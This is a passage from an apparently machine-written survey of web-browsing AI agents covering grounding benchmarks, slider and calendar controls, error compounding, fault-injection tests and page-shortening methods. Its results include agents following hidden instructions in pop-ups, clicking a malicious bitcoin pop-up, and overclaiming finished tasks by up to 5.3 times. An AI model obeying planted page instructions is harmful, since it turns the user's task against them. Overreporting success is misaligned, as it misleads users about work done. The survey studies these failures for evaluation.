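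When the benchmark came out in January 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues raised this to 48.1% without further training by cropping the screenshot before OS-Atlas searched it for the target. GPT-4o guided the cropping by suggesting regions likely to contain the target and elements likely to be near it (a "new" button is often near a "delete" button). A crop needs less shrinking than a full screenshot, so small buttons keep more detail.

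Most later progress relies on some version of this idea. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% with a small model trained to narrow its focus step by step. By October 2026, the highest published score listed in *MHVF* (2026) was 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with the cropping method from *GUI-Lens* (2026). On ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test, the same combination hit 97.0% of text targets and 95.6% of icons on web pages.

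The best systems, then, have nearly solved the problem for visible, clearly described elements on ordinary web pages. Smaller models still struggle with dense screens. In *BiGrounder* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B scores 91.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 but 65.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Icons also remain difficult. The inspection method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised one model's accuracy on icons in engineering-design software from 14.1% to 40.6%, still less than half. A larger model using the method scored 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 44.7% on UI-Vision, another grounding test, so success on one set of screens doesn't guarantee success on another.

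*ScreenHaystack* (2026) inserted the same target at different positions in a screenshot, using a 40-by-40 grid, and found that each model clicked less reliably in some areas of the screen. These "blind zones" differed from model to model. An average score can hide them if few of a benchmark's targets fall there.

All these tests specify what the model should find, and the target is always in the picture. The model also only has to give a single point, which is not enough to operate some controls on the web.

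### Sliders, maps, calendars, menus and players

To move a slider, the agent must press the mouse button on the handle, move the pointer and release it in the right place. For a slider that starts at position $x_0$, is $L$ pixels long and runs from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, releasing the handle at $x$ sets the value

$$v = v_{\min} + \frac{x - x_0}{L}\,(v_{\max} - v_{\min})$$

Suppose our headphone shop has a price slider 200 pixels long that runs from 0 to 1,000 dollars, so each pixel is worth 5 dollars. To set a limit of 50 dollars, the agent must release the handle 10 pixels from the left end. An error of 4 pixels would set the limit to 30 or 70 dollars. Some sliders avoid this problem by accepting the arrow keys or providing a box for typing the number. Dragging also requires a harness that supports it. The basic action set in Aghzal and colleagues' experiment included clicking, typing,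 selecting and hovering, but not dragging.

To enter a date range, the agent has to open the calendar, move to the right month, pick the first day and then pick the last. If the click on the first day misses, the calendar may treat the last day as the start of the range, so both dates are wrong. In a nested menu, a submenu may open only while the pointer is over its parent and close when the pointer leaves, so the agent has to hover, read the new items and move to one of them without closing the submenu.

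On a map, dragging moves the view and scrolling zooms in or out. The place the agent wants may have no element or number until it comes into view, so the agent has to judge from each new picture whether it has gone far enough. Video players have small buttons and a progress bar that works like a slider. On a 600-pixel bar for an hour-long video, each pixel covers six seconds. WebArena-Pro's `watch` action lets an agent request a stretch of video by its start and end times instead, but with an ordinary player the agent has to operate the controls.

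### CAP

In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around controls like these. They started from a component library that web developers use and listed 64 types of complex action and 56 types of visual perception, such as reading a value from a chart or noticing that a panel is closed. A browser agent explored 108 popular websites and recorded which types each one involved. Language models then combined the sites into tasks, and annotators reviewed every task and carried it out on the live sites.

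The resulting 420 tasks involve, on average, three websites, seven complex actions and four perception demands. The instructions describe what the user wants and leave the agent to find the controls. In one task, a scriptwriter researching AI ethics asks for five well-rated science-fiction films from IMDb, viewers' comments on them from Letterboxd, related novels from Goodreads, frequently cited papers from Semantic Scholar, and long video analyses of two of the films from YouTube. That task has 17 action points and 8 perception points, both well above average.

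Xu and colleagues tested eight agents on 198 of the tasks. Five were commercial products, which they ran in November and December 2025. The other three used the open-source Browser-Use harness with different models and a limit of 50 steps. For comparison, twelve computer science graduate students also attempted tasks, with an hour for each. An agent succeeds only if its answer passes every item on an automatically generated checklist, but the partial completion score gives credit for passing some items. The action and perception scores are the shares of action items and perception items that the agent passed.

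| Agent | Success | Partial completion | Action score | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Genspark | 5.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Dia | 4.0% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 21.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Browser-Use, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.9% | 25.0% | 33.7% | 34.2% |
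| Browser-Use, GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| People | 10.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |

The best agent had a success rate of 8.0%, and people (bottom row) reached only 10.0%. People usually failed because they left out one requirement of a long request, and Comet beat them on partial completion by 13 points. The success rates mostly reflect how strict the checklist is. The rates for the commercial products are also a year old, and stronger models have appeared since.

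The eight agents scored slightly lower on perception than on action, averaging 31.5% and 35.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that perception is the worse bottleneck, but the difference is small and doesn't hold for every agent. Six scored lower on perception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same on both, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better on perception. The lowest score for any type of item was zero, for reading values from charts, which is a perception task. Some actions were nearly as hard, with agents scoring 8.7% on manipulating the nodes of a tree-shaped list and 11.0% on selecting date ranges.

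The two scores are also hard to separate because many sites show the relevant information only after the user filters, drags or hovers over something. If the agent fails to do that, the chart value or price never appears, and the failed action can also count as a perception failure. This alone could produce a gap of a few points.

The human results also cast doubt on what the scores measure. The students scored 34% on perception and Comet scored 58%, but it is hard to believe that Comet is that much better than graduate students at looking at web pages. The checklist covers the final answer, so someone who reads a chart correctly but forgets to report the value fails the item. Part of Comet's lead may come from reporting more, since it produced about 104,000 tokens of output per task, while the other agents for which Xu and colleagues give a figure produced 3,000 to 8,000.

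Yuan and colleagues offer some independent evidence that vision matters. On WebForge's 934 tasks, set on artificial websites, Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% with a screenshot and the DOM but 59.2% with the DOM alone. On the hardest tasks, its success rate fell from 58.0% to 34.8% without the screenshot. This comparison measures only the effect of removing the screenshot, so we can't tell from it whether agents that have one fail more often at reading a chart or at dragging a slider.

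CAP's results support a narrower claim, that agents in late 2025 were very bad at reading exact values from charts. To test the broader claim, researchers could have a person do part of the work, as Zheng and colleagues did. The person would operate the difficult controls in one set of runs and tell the agent what the charts and pictures show in another. Whichever kind of help raised the success rate more would point to the larger bottleneck.

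## Acting over many steps while the page changes

An agent that reads pages well and clicks accurately can still fail a task with many steps because of one early mistake or a page change that the agent didn't cause. In most tests, agents score lower on longer tasks. But long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways, and part of the drop comes from testers' limits on the number of steps.

### What changes a page

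Most changes follow from the agent's own actions. Ticking a filter shortens the list of products, and logging in brings up a menu of account options. Many of these changes last after the agent leaves the page. A shop may apply the same filter to later searches, and a cart keeps its contents until someone empties it.

Pages also change by themselves. Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, propose software that would watch for such events. Their examples include cookie banners that appear on a timer, content that arrives late, expired sessions that redirect the user, and outside scripts that rearrange the layout. An agent is badly placed to deal with these because some seconds pass between its observation and its action. If an advert loads above the "Add to Cart" button in that time, the button moves down, and a click at the old coordinates hits the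 advert. An agent that names the button by number avoids this error but may still be acting on an out-of-date price. (Companies also redesign their sites over months, which mainly troubles the people who maintain benchmarks.)

Some changes, such as a purchase or a sent message, are irreversible. If the agent adds the wrong headphones to the cart, it can remove them in one extra step, but once it has placed the order, it can only ask the shop to cancel.

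### A filter left on

Suppose our agent is on the results page for wireless headphones and means to tick "Under $50", but ticks the box beside it, for the brand "Aria". The shop now lists only Aria headphones, and the cheapest pair costs $64.

The agent reads this page correctly and decides to look further. It sorts the list by price, and the $64 pair appears first. It searches for "cheap wireless headphones", but the brand filter stays on and the same products appear. It opens the second page of results and finds only more expensive pairs. Then it stops and reports that the shop has no wireless headphones under $50, although the Tempo pair costs $42.50.

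Only the click on the filter was wrong. Every later action was a sensible response to the page the agent saw, which is one reason graders find it hard to locate the step that ruined a run. Each new observation contained a line such as `[640] checkbox 'Aria' checked`, so the agent could have cleared the box at any point and found the Tempo pair on the next page.

Gaur and Lane describe a similar chain of errors in an invented example, in which a user asks for wireless headphones under $200. A consent banner covers the cart button, and the agent accepts the cookies and believes it has added a pair to the cart. When it finds the cart empty, it starts a new search, forgets the request and goes to the checkout with a wired pair at $350. Mo and colleagues report a real case from EspoCRM, an application for managing customers. After the agent's fifth interaction, the page contained everything it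 needed, but the agent misread it, carried on and gave a wrong answer.

### Success over n steps

A simple formula shows how quickly small error rates add up. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and the agent must get all of them right. The chance of success is then a product of conditional chances:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{step } 1) \cdot P(\text{step } 2 \mid \text{step } 1) \cdots P(\text{step } n \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } n-1)$$

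If the steps are independent and each succeeds with the same probability $p$, every factor equals $p$ and

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% | about 693 steps |

By the same formula, an agent needs $p = 0.5^{1/50}$, or about 0.986, to have an even chance of completing 50 steps without an error. That means it can make at most roughly one error in 70 steps on average.

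The last column of the table illustrates a point from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Improving an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the agent has even odds of completing ten times as long. Short tests can therefore make progress appear to be slowing when the length of task that models can complete is growing fast.

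### Recovery, hard steps and repeated errors

The formula treats every error as fatal, and on the web most errors aren't. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a mistake with probability $r$. The chance of getting past each step rises to

$$p + (1 - p)\,r$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.6$, this comes to 0.98, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 67%. The repairs take extra steps, which matters if the agent has a step budget. For an irreversible action, $r$ is close to zero, so an agent should check much more before it presses "Place order" than before it opens a menu.

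Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 19 easy steps, which an agent gets right 99.9% of the time, and one date picker, which it gets right 40% of the time. The agent's overall chance of success is 39%, close to the 36% for an agent that gets every step right 95% of the time. But if the task gets 20 more easy steps, the first agent's chance drops only to 38%, while the second's drops to 13%. We can't tell these agents apart by their scores on 20-step tasks, even though they need quite different improvements.

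Errors may also make further errors likelier. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained their own errors, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were not immune, though letting a model reason before it answers reduced the effect. If every error were fatal, self-conditioning would make no difference to success, because the attempt would already have failed. It matters for agents that recover, since a repaired mistake usually stays in the history that the model reads. (Long histories can also trap an agent in a loop, a problem of memory more than of arithmetic.)

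### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of the formula on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured each task's length by the time a person needs for it. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. Success then halves over a fixed length of task, just as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed time:

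$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times $T_{50}$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a $T_{50}$ of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, while METR had measured 15.

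Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's more complicated one. A constant hazard would suggest that tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord said that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task. The analysis also measures task length in minutes of human work rather than clicks.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall over the course of a task, and found that it fell, contrary to the constant-rate hypothesis. Ord accepted this in February 2026 and concluded that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than $T_{50}$, and worse on shorter ones.

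*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that such a curve can't settle the question. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are on easy sites, where it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and half are on hard sites, where it gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes 65% of 10-step tasks, 51% of 20-step tasks and 42% of 40-step tasks. The failure rate per step seems to fall as tasks get longer, but it is constant on each site. The agent fails nearly all the longer tasks on hard sites, so nearly all its successes on long tasks come from easy sites.

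Running every task twice can show whether the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, changes within a task. In this example, the agent succeeds on both runs of a 10-step task 51% of the time, the same as its success rate on a single 20-step run. The two rates always match when the hazard within each task is constant, because succeeding twice over 10 steps means getting past 20 steps of the same difficulty. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, a single run with the same success rate as two shorter runs is more than twice as long as each of them. If the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

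Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model for which the hazard clearly fell. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, it appeared to rise. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The data therefore no longer support the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, but they don't establish the opposite either. For web tasks, $p^n$ is best used as a baseline for checking whether agents do better or worse than they would if their errors were independent.

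### Long tasks on web benchmarks

EntWorld, Mo and colleagues' test on six business applications, breaks down results by task length, but the figures can't be ordinary success rates, though they seem to show a collapse on long tasks. GPT-4.1 is listed at 34.0% on tasks of fewer than 5 steps and 2.7% on tasks of more than 15. An overall success rate is an average of the rates for short, medium and long tasks, so it can't be higher than all three, yet GPT-4.1's overall rate was 47.6%. The other agents' figures have the same problem.

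| Agent | Under 5 steps | 5 to 15 steps | Over 15 steps | Sum | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.0% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 9.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| EntWorld's agent, trained on recordings | 8.8% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 17.4% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

For three of the four agents, the figures add up exactly to the overall rate, so they are probably shares of the whole benchmark. If so, 2.7% of all tasks were long ones that GPT-4.1 completed. If length is a property of the task, the third row implies that at least a quarter of all tasks were long, and GPT-4.1 completed at most about a tenth of those. But by the same reasoning, the agent trained on recordings was much better at long tasks than at short ones, which is odd. The lengths may instead be the number of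 steps each agent took, in which case the row for GPT-4.1 mostly shows that its successful runs were short. Mo and colleagues conclude that length doesn't directly track difficulty across the six applications.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. Its benchmark has 200 tasks on live websites. A language model created most of them by combining or expanding the browsing histories of 248 volunteers into longer errands. A typical request is more than 270 words long. One task is to list ten knee surgeons in New York, leave each surgeon's official page open in a tab, and enter the details in a spreadsheet. A judge checks about six requirements per task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them.

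With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones, for 44.5% overall. GPT-5.4 completed 80.0% of the easy tasks and 3.7% of the hard ones.

Much of this drop came from the step limit. Opus ran out of steps on 39% of the tasks, and when Jang and colleagues allowed it 200 steps, its overall score rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, its score rose from about 10% to 64.5%. The small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B completed only one of those 76 tasks, whether it was allowed 100 steps or 200, and it seldom reached the limit. A low score on long tasks can therefore mean either that the agent needs more steps or that it can't complete the tasks even with more steps, and a longer run is needed to distinguish the two.

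The formula predicts too few completed tasks here. On the hard tasks, Opus met 53.2% of the requirements on average. If it met each of six requirements independently at that rate, it would meet all six about 2% of the time, but it completed 11.0% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 met 33.8% on average, which by the same calculation would give it about one completed task in 700, but it completed 3.7%. The requirements each model met were concentrated in some tasks rather than spread evenly across all of them.

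Many failures happened because the agents divided their effort badly, and a higher success rate per click would not have helped much. Opus often kept gathering information and never wrote the document the user had asked for. On a task about a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices and filtering baseball fixtures, then ran out of steps before writing the plan. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a long, correct plan but ended the run after a few steps, in some cases without touching the browser. Both models scored zero on the broadest tasks, such as planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, because they got stuck on the first stage.

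The hard tasks in Odysseys also differ from the easy ones in ways other than length. Jang and colleagues defined difficulty by the number of planned steps and the number of websites, so both rise with difficulty. A language model instructed to write long tasks produced 80 of the 109 hard ones, and these require more comparing and summarising. The tasks involve no purchases or form submissions, so the benchmark can't measure how length affects an agent that has to take irreversible steps.

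In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues compared the 204 of their 300 tasks that stay on one site with the 96 that involve two or more, such as summarising a support ticket in a page on a separate note-taking site. All agents had 50 steps.

| Agent | One site | Several sites | One-site rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.7% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 67.2% | 52.1% | 45.2% |
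| GenericAgent, Gemma 4 31B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.8% | 9.4% | 10.8% |

All 13 agents in the study did worse on tasks that involve several sites. The last column, which is not part of the study, gives the rate we would expect if such a task were two independent one-site tasks in a row. The two weaker agents score close to that rate, while the two strongest score above it, Claude Code by 12 points. With only 96 tasks, each score could be off by up to 10 points, so the margin for Codex may be chance. The comparison is also rough because the parts of a cross-site task may be easier than a whole one-site task. But the agent has to learn a second interface and carry facts, such as a ticket's owner, from one site to the other, which may explain more of the drop in scores than the number of clicks does.

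Accumulated errors may not be the only reason agents fail at long tasks. *MMInA* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,050 tasks made up of "hops", each of which the agent completes on one website. GPT-4V, which is much weaker than current agents, completed 42.9% of the one-hop tasks, 3.0% of those with two to four hops, and none with five or more. People's success rate fell only from 99.0% to 88.1%. The agents tested also failed at the early hops more often when the task had more hops in total. If errors merely accumulated, the start of a long task would be as easy as the start of a short one. A longer request may be harder to act on from the outset, or the longer tasks may have begun on harder sites.

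### Faults added on purpose

Long and short tasks differ in many ways, so a cleaner way to study changing pages is to keep the task the same and disturb the site. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) did this with a program that sits between the agent and the website and alters the traffic. The program could delay a page and replace it with a connection error, or return a server error. In both cases a person would refresh the page. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, and the benchmarks were WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, which uses imitations of popular sites.

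| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about 3 because the agent declared the task impossible and stopped. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors, probably because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails. Telling this agent to refresh the page restored almost all of its lost success, so it could recover but hadn't tried to. The same advice helped only partly on WebArena and didn't help with network errors on REAL.

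Kara and colleagues also tested a malicious pop-up that promised free bitcoin and led to another website. GPT-4o clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks. Sometimes it then tried to continue the task on the wrong site, for instance by typing "laptop" into the search box.

GPT-4o was already an old model by then. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten artificial websites. Each task ran on the normal site and on six altered versions, with a limit of 100 steps. The main measure is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field, so an agent can score well without finishing a task. The table gives the average over the eight models and the number of steps needed by computer science students, who passed every checkpoint.

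| Version of the site | Checkpoints passed by agents | Steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.3% | 7.0 |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1% | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 9.7 |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 7.8 |
| The same, without an explanation | 26.2% | 7.7 |

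Agents can evidently handle a click that does nothing, at least when the same click works the second time. With actions failing at random 35% of the time, an agent that never retried would complete seven steps in a row only 5% of the time, yet the average score fell by just 8 points. The students' step count also fits simple retrying, since seven successful actions take about 11 attempts at that failure rate.

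The double-click rule defeats that strategy, because a single click on these sites only selects the item, however often the agent repeats it. Without an explanation of the rule, agents that kept trying used an average of 91 steps, compared with 62 on the normal site. Even with written instructions on the page, their score fell by 23 points. This result shows that agents tend to repeat a failed action when they should question what the action does. It is weak evidence of how often they will meet the problem, because few real websites require a double click to follow a link.

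Agents were also poor at recognising their own failures. They reported success more often than they achieved it even on the normal sites, and under the altered click rules they claimed up to 5.3 times as many completed tasks as they had completed. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished stops with steps left in its budget that it could have used to find the mistake.

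## Fitting one page into the context window

An agent reads a page at every step, so the amount of text it must process grows with both the length of the pages and the number of steps. Some pages are too long to fit in a model's context window. Others fit, but contain so much irrelevant text that weaker models make more mistakes. Designers shorten pages for both reasons, although a strong model can do better with the longer version.

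### How long pages are

WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support requests, orders and staff records. In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) measured the HTML of one page at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens after removing scripts, styles and empty elements. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, could accept 128,000 tokens, so they gave their agents accessibility trees instead of HTML.

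In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) collected 52 pages from 18 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The pages' HTML averaged about 140,000 tokens, estimated from file size, and 42% of the pages exceeded GPT-4o's context window. Nearly all 52 would fit in a million-token window.

Visitors read very little of this text. When Schiepanski and Piël reduced each page to its full text plus bare links, buttons and form fields, the average page fell to about 5,200 tokens, or 4% of the original. Most of the rest is nested wrappers and attributes (the settings inside a tag). The `class` attribute, which developers use mainly for styling, appears on so many elements that deleting it removed nearly half of a partly trimmed page.

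An agent also acts on very little of a page. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, counted an average of 2,473 nodes per page in Mind2Web, the collection of recorded tasks, and a median of six actions on a page during a task. (The agent may still need to read prices and labels that it never clicks.)

The crudest remedy is to cut the page off at a fixed length. Drouin and colleagues' harness did this, removing text from the end whenever a prompt was too long. This method removes elements according to their position in the code, regardless of how useful they are to the agent. It might remove the last ten products and the next-page link from a results page, or the "Submit" button from a form. Cutting HTML also breaks its syntax by removing closing tags.

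In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) found that cutting accessibility trees off at 5,000 tokens lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 53.6% to 44.5% on WorkArena and from 36.5% to 29.1% on 381 WebArena tasks.

### Choosing what to keep

Observation reduction is any method that shortens a page's description before the model reads it. A good method removes what the agent won't need, but it has to select what to remove before the agent has worked out what to do.

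An early approach was to rank a page's elements by relevance to the task. Mind2Web (2023) trained a small model to score each HTML element and passed only the highest-scoring ones to the main model. Later systems rank by shared keywords or by similarity of meaning. Ranking tends to miss elements that matter for reasons the instruction doesn't mention. For example, an agent asked to buy wireless headphones may first have to press a button labelled "Accept all", which has no words in common with the request.

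A harness can instead keep only the part of the page visible in the browser window. Zhou and colleagues built this option into WebArena for models with short context windows. It avoids having to decide which parts of the page are relevant, but the agent must scroll to find the rest, as with a screenshot.

The accessibility tree is the most common way to shorten a page. On WorkArena it averages about 6,700 tokens, roughly an eighth of the HTML that the same harness supplies. However, the labels it relies on are often missing. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that, in one collection of interface data, descriptions were missing from about 43% of the elements counted as needing one and from 73% of input controls. The count includes some decorative images that need no description, and the rates may differ for web pages.

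Simple rules can shorten the tree further. A labelled button often appears as two lines, `button 'Add to Cart'` followed by `StaticText 'Add to Cart'`. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a program that deletes the second line whenever the first already contains its text. This removes only repeated text and needs no language model. Takeshita and colleagues also shortened long paragraphs in their restructured desktop trees, which used 22% of the original tokens.

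### FocusAgent

Rules can't determine which of 50 products matters to a particular user, so some designers use a second, cheaper language model to select the relevant parts of the page. In FocusAgent, the harness numbers every line of the accessibility tree and sends it to this model with the user's request. The model returns the ranges of lines to keep. The harness replaces the others with a note such as "pruned 181 lines" and sends the result to the main model, which chooses the action.

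Kerboua and colleagues compared this with other methods on 330 WorkArena tasks, always using GPT-4.1 as the main model. The keyword method splits the tree into pieces and keeps the ten that best match the request and the agent's past actions.

| Method | Share of tree removed | Success | Cost of all 330 tasks, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 0% | 53.6% | 55.6 |
| Cut off at 5,000 tokens | 44% | 44.5% | 28.3 |
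| Keywords, 200-token pieces | 56% | 45.8% | 23.3 |
| Keywords, 400-token pieces | 32% | 53.3% | 34.3 |
| FocusAgent, GPT-4.1-mini selecting | 51% | 51.5% | 45.1 |
| FocusAgent, GPT-5-mini selecting | 61% | 53.2% | 38.1 |

FocusAgent removed over half of the tree with little or no loss, but keyword matching with 400-token pieces did equally well for less money. The argument for using a second model to select lines is that nobody has to find the right piece size. Halving that size lowered the keyword method's score by 7.5 points. However, FocusAgent is sensitive to the selecting model's prompt. On 114 WebArena forum tasks, the agent succeeded on 52.6% when the prompt said to keep any line the model was unsure about, and on 39.5% when it only asked for relevant lines.

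The model that selects the lines must also be fairly capable. With the small open-weight Qwen3-8B selecting, success on WorkArena fell to 43.9%. The extra call is slow, too. With GPT-4.1-mini selecting, an average step took 10.1 seconds of model time instead of 2.5.

Kerboua and colleagues examined the tasks that an agent completed with the whole tree but failed with the shortened one. In one, the agent had to order an iPad mini with a particular colour and storage size. Those options appeared only after a click on a "Preview" button, which the selecting model had left out. The agent scrolled in search of them until it ran out of steps. In others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to report values from charts. With the whole tree, it read them from the charts' text labels and answered in one step. When the selecting model dropped those labels, the agent used all 15 steps browsing other pages. In both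 cases, the agent could not tell that the page contained what it needed.

Removing text also removes some attacks. Kerboua and colleagues tested pop-ups containing hidden instructions to visit another website. GPT-4.1 followed them in 90.4% of the forum tasks when it read the whole tree, and in 1.0% when the selecting model was told to leave out suspicious text. In the second case, however, the agent completed only 2.0% of the tasks, because the pop-up still covered the page and the selecting model had deleted its close button, which contained the hidden instructions.

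### D2Snap

Schiepanski and Piël's D2Snap instead shrinks a page's HTML without using any information about the task. It merges neighbouring parts of the DOM, an idea borrowed from image resizing, which merges neighbouring pixels but keeps the picture recognisable. It has three settings, each between 0 and 1, and higher values remove more.

The element setting, $r_e$, controls how much of the nesting disappears. D2Snap merges an element at depth $d$ in the tree, where the outermost element has depth 1, if

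$$d > 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \lfloor d \cdot r_e \rfloor > \lfloor (d-1) \cdot r_e \rfloor$$

Merging deletes the element's own tags and leaves its contents in place. At $r_e = 0.5$ this removes every second level, and at 0.9 it removes nine levels in ten. Merging skips links, buttons and other interactive elements. Headings and similar formatting become Markdown, a shorter notation in which `##` marks a heading.

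D2Snap deletes every attribute that scores below the attribute setting, $r_a$. The scores come from GPT-4o, which rated each standard attribute once for its relevance to the user interface. A link's address scored 0.91, `class` 0.77 and `style` 0.10. Attributes that GPT-4o did not rate score zero.

The text setting, $r_t$, shortens passages of several sentences. A ranking algorithm called TextRank puts the sentences most typical of the passage first, and from $n$ sentences D2Snap keeps

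$$\max\left(\lceil (1 - r_t)\, n \rceil,\ 1\right)$$

in their original order. A one-sentence label therefore always survives.

Here is an invented product from our headphone shop:

```
<section class="results">
  <div class="grid" data-track="r1">
    <div class="card" tabindex="0">
      <h2>Tempo Wireless Headphones</h2>
      <p>Light headphones with a 30-hour battery. A favourite!</p>
      <button type="button">Add to Cart</button>
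    </div>
  </div>
</section>
```

With $r_e = 0.9$, $r_a = 0.3$ and $r_t = 0.6$, it becomes:

```
<section class="results">
  ## Tempo Wireless Headphones
  Light headphones with a 30-hour battery.
  <button type="button">Add to Cart</button>
</section>
```

These settings keep the button and the product name but remove the element that grouped them. On a page with 20 products, the agent would have to infer from the order of the lines which button belongs to which product. The settings also delete `placeholder`, the grey hint inside an empty text box, because GPT-4o scored it at 0.25. If that hint is a field's only label, the agent receives the field without a label.

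To test D2Snap, Schiepanski and Piël gave GPT-4o one stored page at a time and asked which elements it would use to advance the task. Two engineers had already marked the valid choices. The test measures whether the model picks the right elements on a single page, so the success rates don't directly measure whether it can finish a task.

| What GPT-4o received | Success on 52 pages | Average tokens | Share of window |
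|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with numbered boxes, plus a list of the elements | 67% | 3,780 | 3.0% |
| The list of elements alone | 62% | 1,460 | 1.1% |
| Plain screenshot | 2% | 2,290 | 1.8% |
| Raw HTML | 42% | 139,780 | 109.2% |
| D2Snap at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 | 73% | 21,130 | 16.5% |
| D2Snap with all three settings at 1 | 42% | 4,690 | 3.7% |

Every page that D2Snap shortened fitted in the window. D2Snap beat labelled screenshots by three pages out of 52, but this difference is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.6 points worse to 26 points better). Schiepanski and Piël also chose the D2Snap settings after seeing the results, from four combinations that tied for the best score. So the experiment gives no good reason to prefer D2Snap to labelled screenshots, which used less than a fifth as much of the window.

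With raw HTML, GPT-4o succeeded on 22 pages, and 22 others were too long for its context window. If the overlong pages were all counted as failures, it succeeded on 22 of the 30 pages that fitted, or 73%, the same rate as with D2Snap. The shorter pages may have been easier, but there is no sign here that the clutter in raw HTML hurt its performance on them.

Schiepanski and Piël varied the settings one at a time, starting from 0.3 for all three. Raising the attribute setting to 0.9 halved the size of the pages and lowered the success rate from 71% to 67%. Raising the element setting cut page size by 18%, and raising the text setting cut it by 2%. Neither change lowered the success rate. With all three settings at 1, the success rate fell to 42%, which they take as evidence that HTML structure helps the model. But the model had to name each element by a CSS selector, a code that usually relies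 on attributes and nesting. With both gone, it would have had to identify a button by counting, so the answer format may explain some of the drop.

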